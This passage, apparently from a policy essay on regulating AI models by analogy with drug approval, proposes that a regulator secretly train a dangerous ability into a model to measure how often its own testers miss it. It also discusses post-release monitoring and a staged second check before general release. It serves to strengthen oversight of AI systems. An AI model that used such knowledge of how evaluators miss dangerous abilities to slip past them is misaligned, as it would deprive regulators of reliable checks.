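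An AI office could also plant a fault and see whether testers find it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes the thing that a monitor is supposed to watch and checks whether the monitor reports it. The office could train a dangerous ability into a model, keep the model in a secure environment and submit it to its own testers. Doing this repeatedly would show how often its testers miss a dangerous ability, and the equivalent rate is very hard to obtain for patents or drugs. It would work best if the planted model looked like a routine update, because testers would be suspicious of a major model they had never heard of.

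Monitoring after release can find harms that nobody thought to test for. Developers that run their own models can see how people use them in far more detail than the FDA gets from voluntary reports, but the office would need a right to that data. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that results from one version of a model may not apply to another. Drug companies' record on promised follow-up studies suggests that an office should not rely on a promise of later study when deciding whether to approve a model.

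Cohen and colleagues' idea of a second check before sale would suit AI models approved in a rush quite well. The office could clear a model for a small group of trusted users while another team repeated the most important tests, then allow general release a few weeks later. If the model's weights were downloadable, any early user could leak them, so the second check would have to come before anyone outside received a copy.
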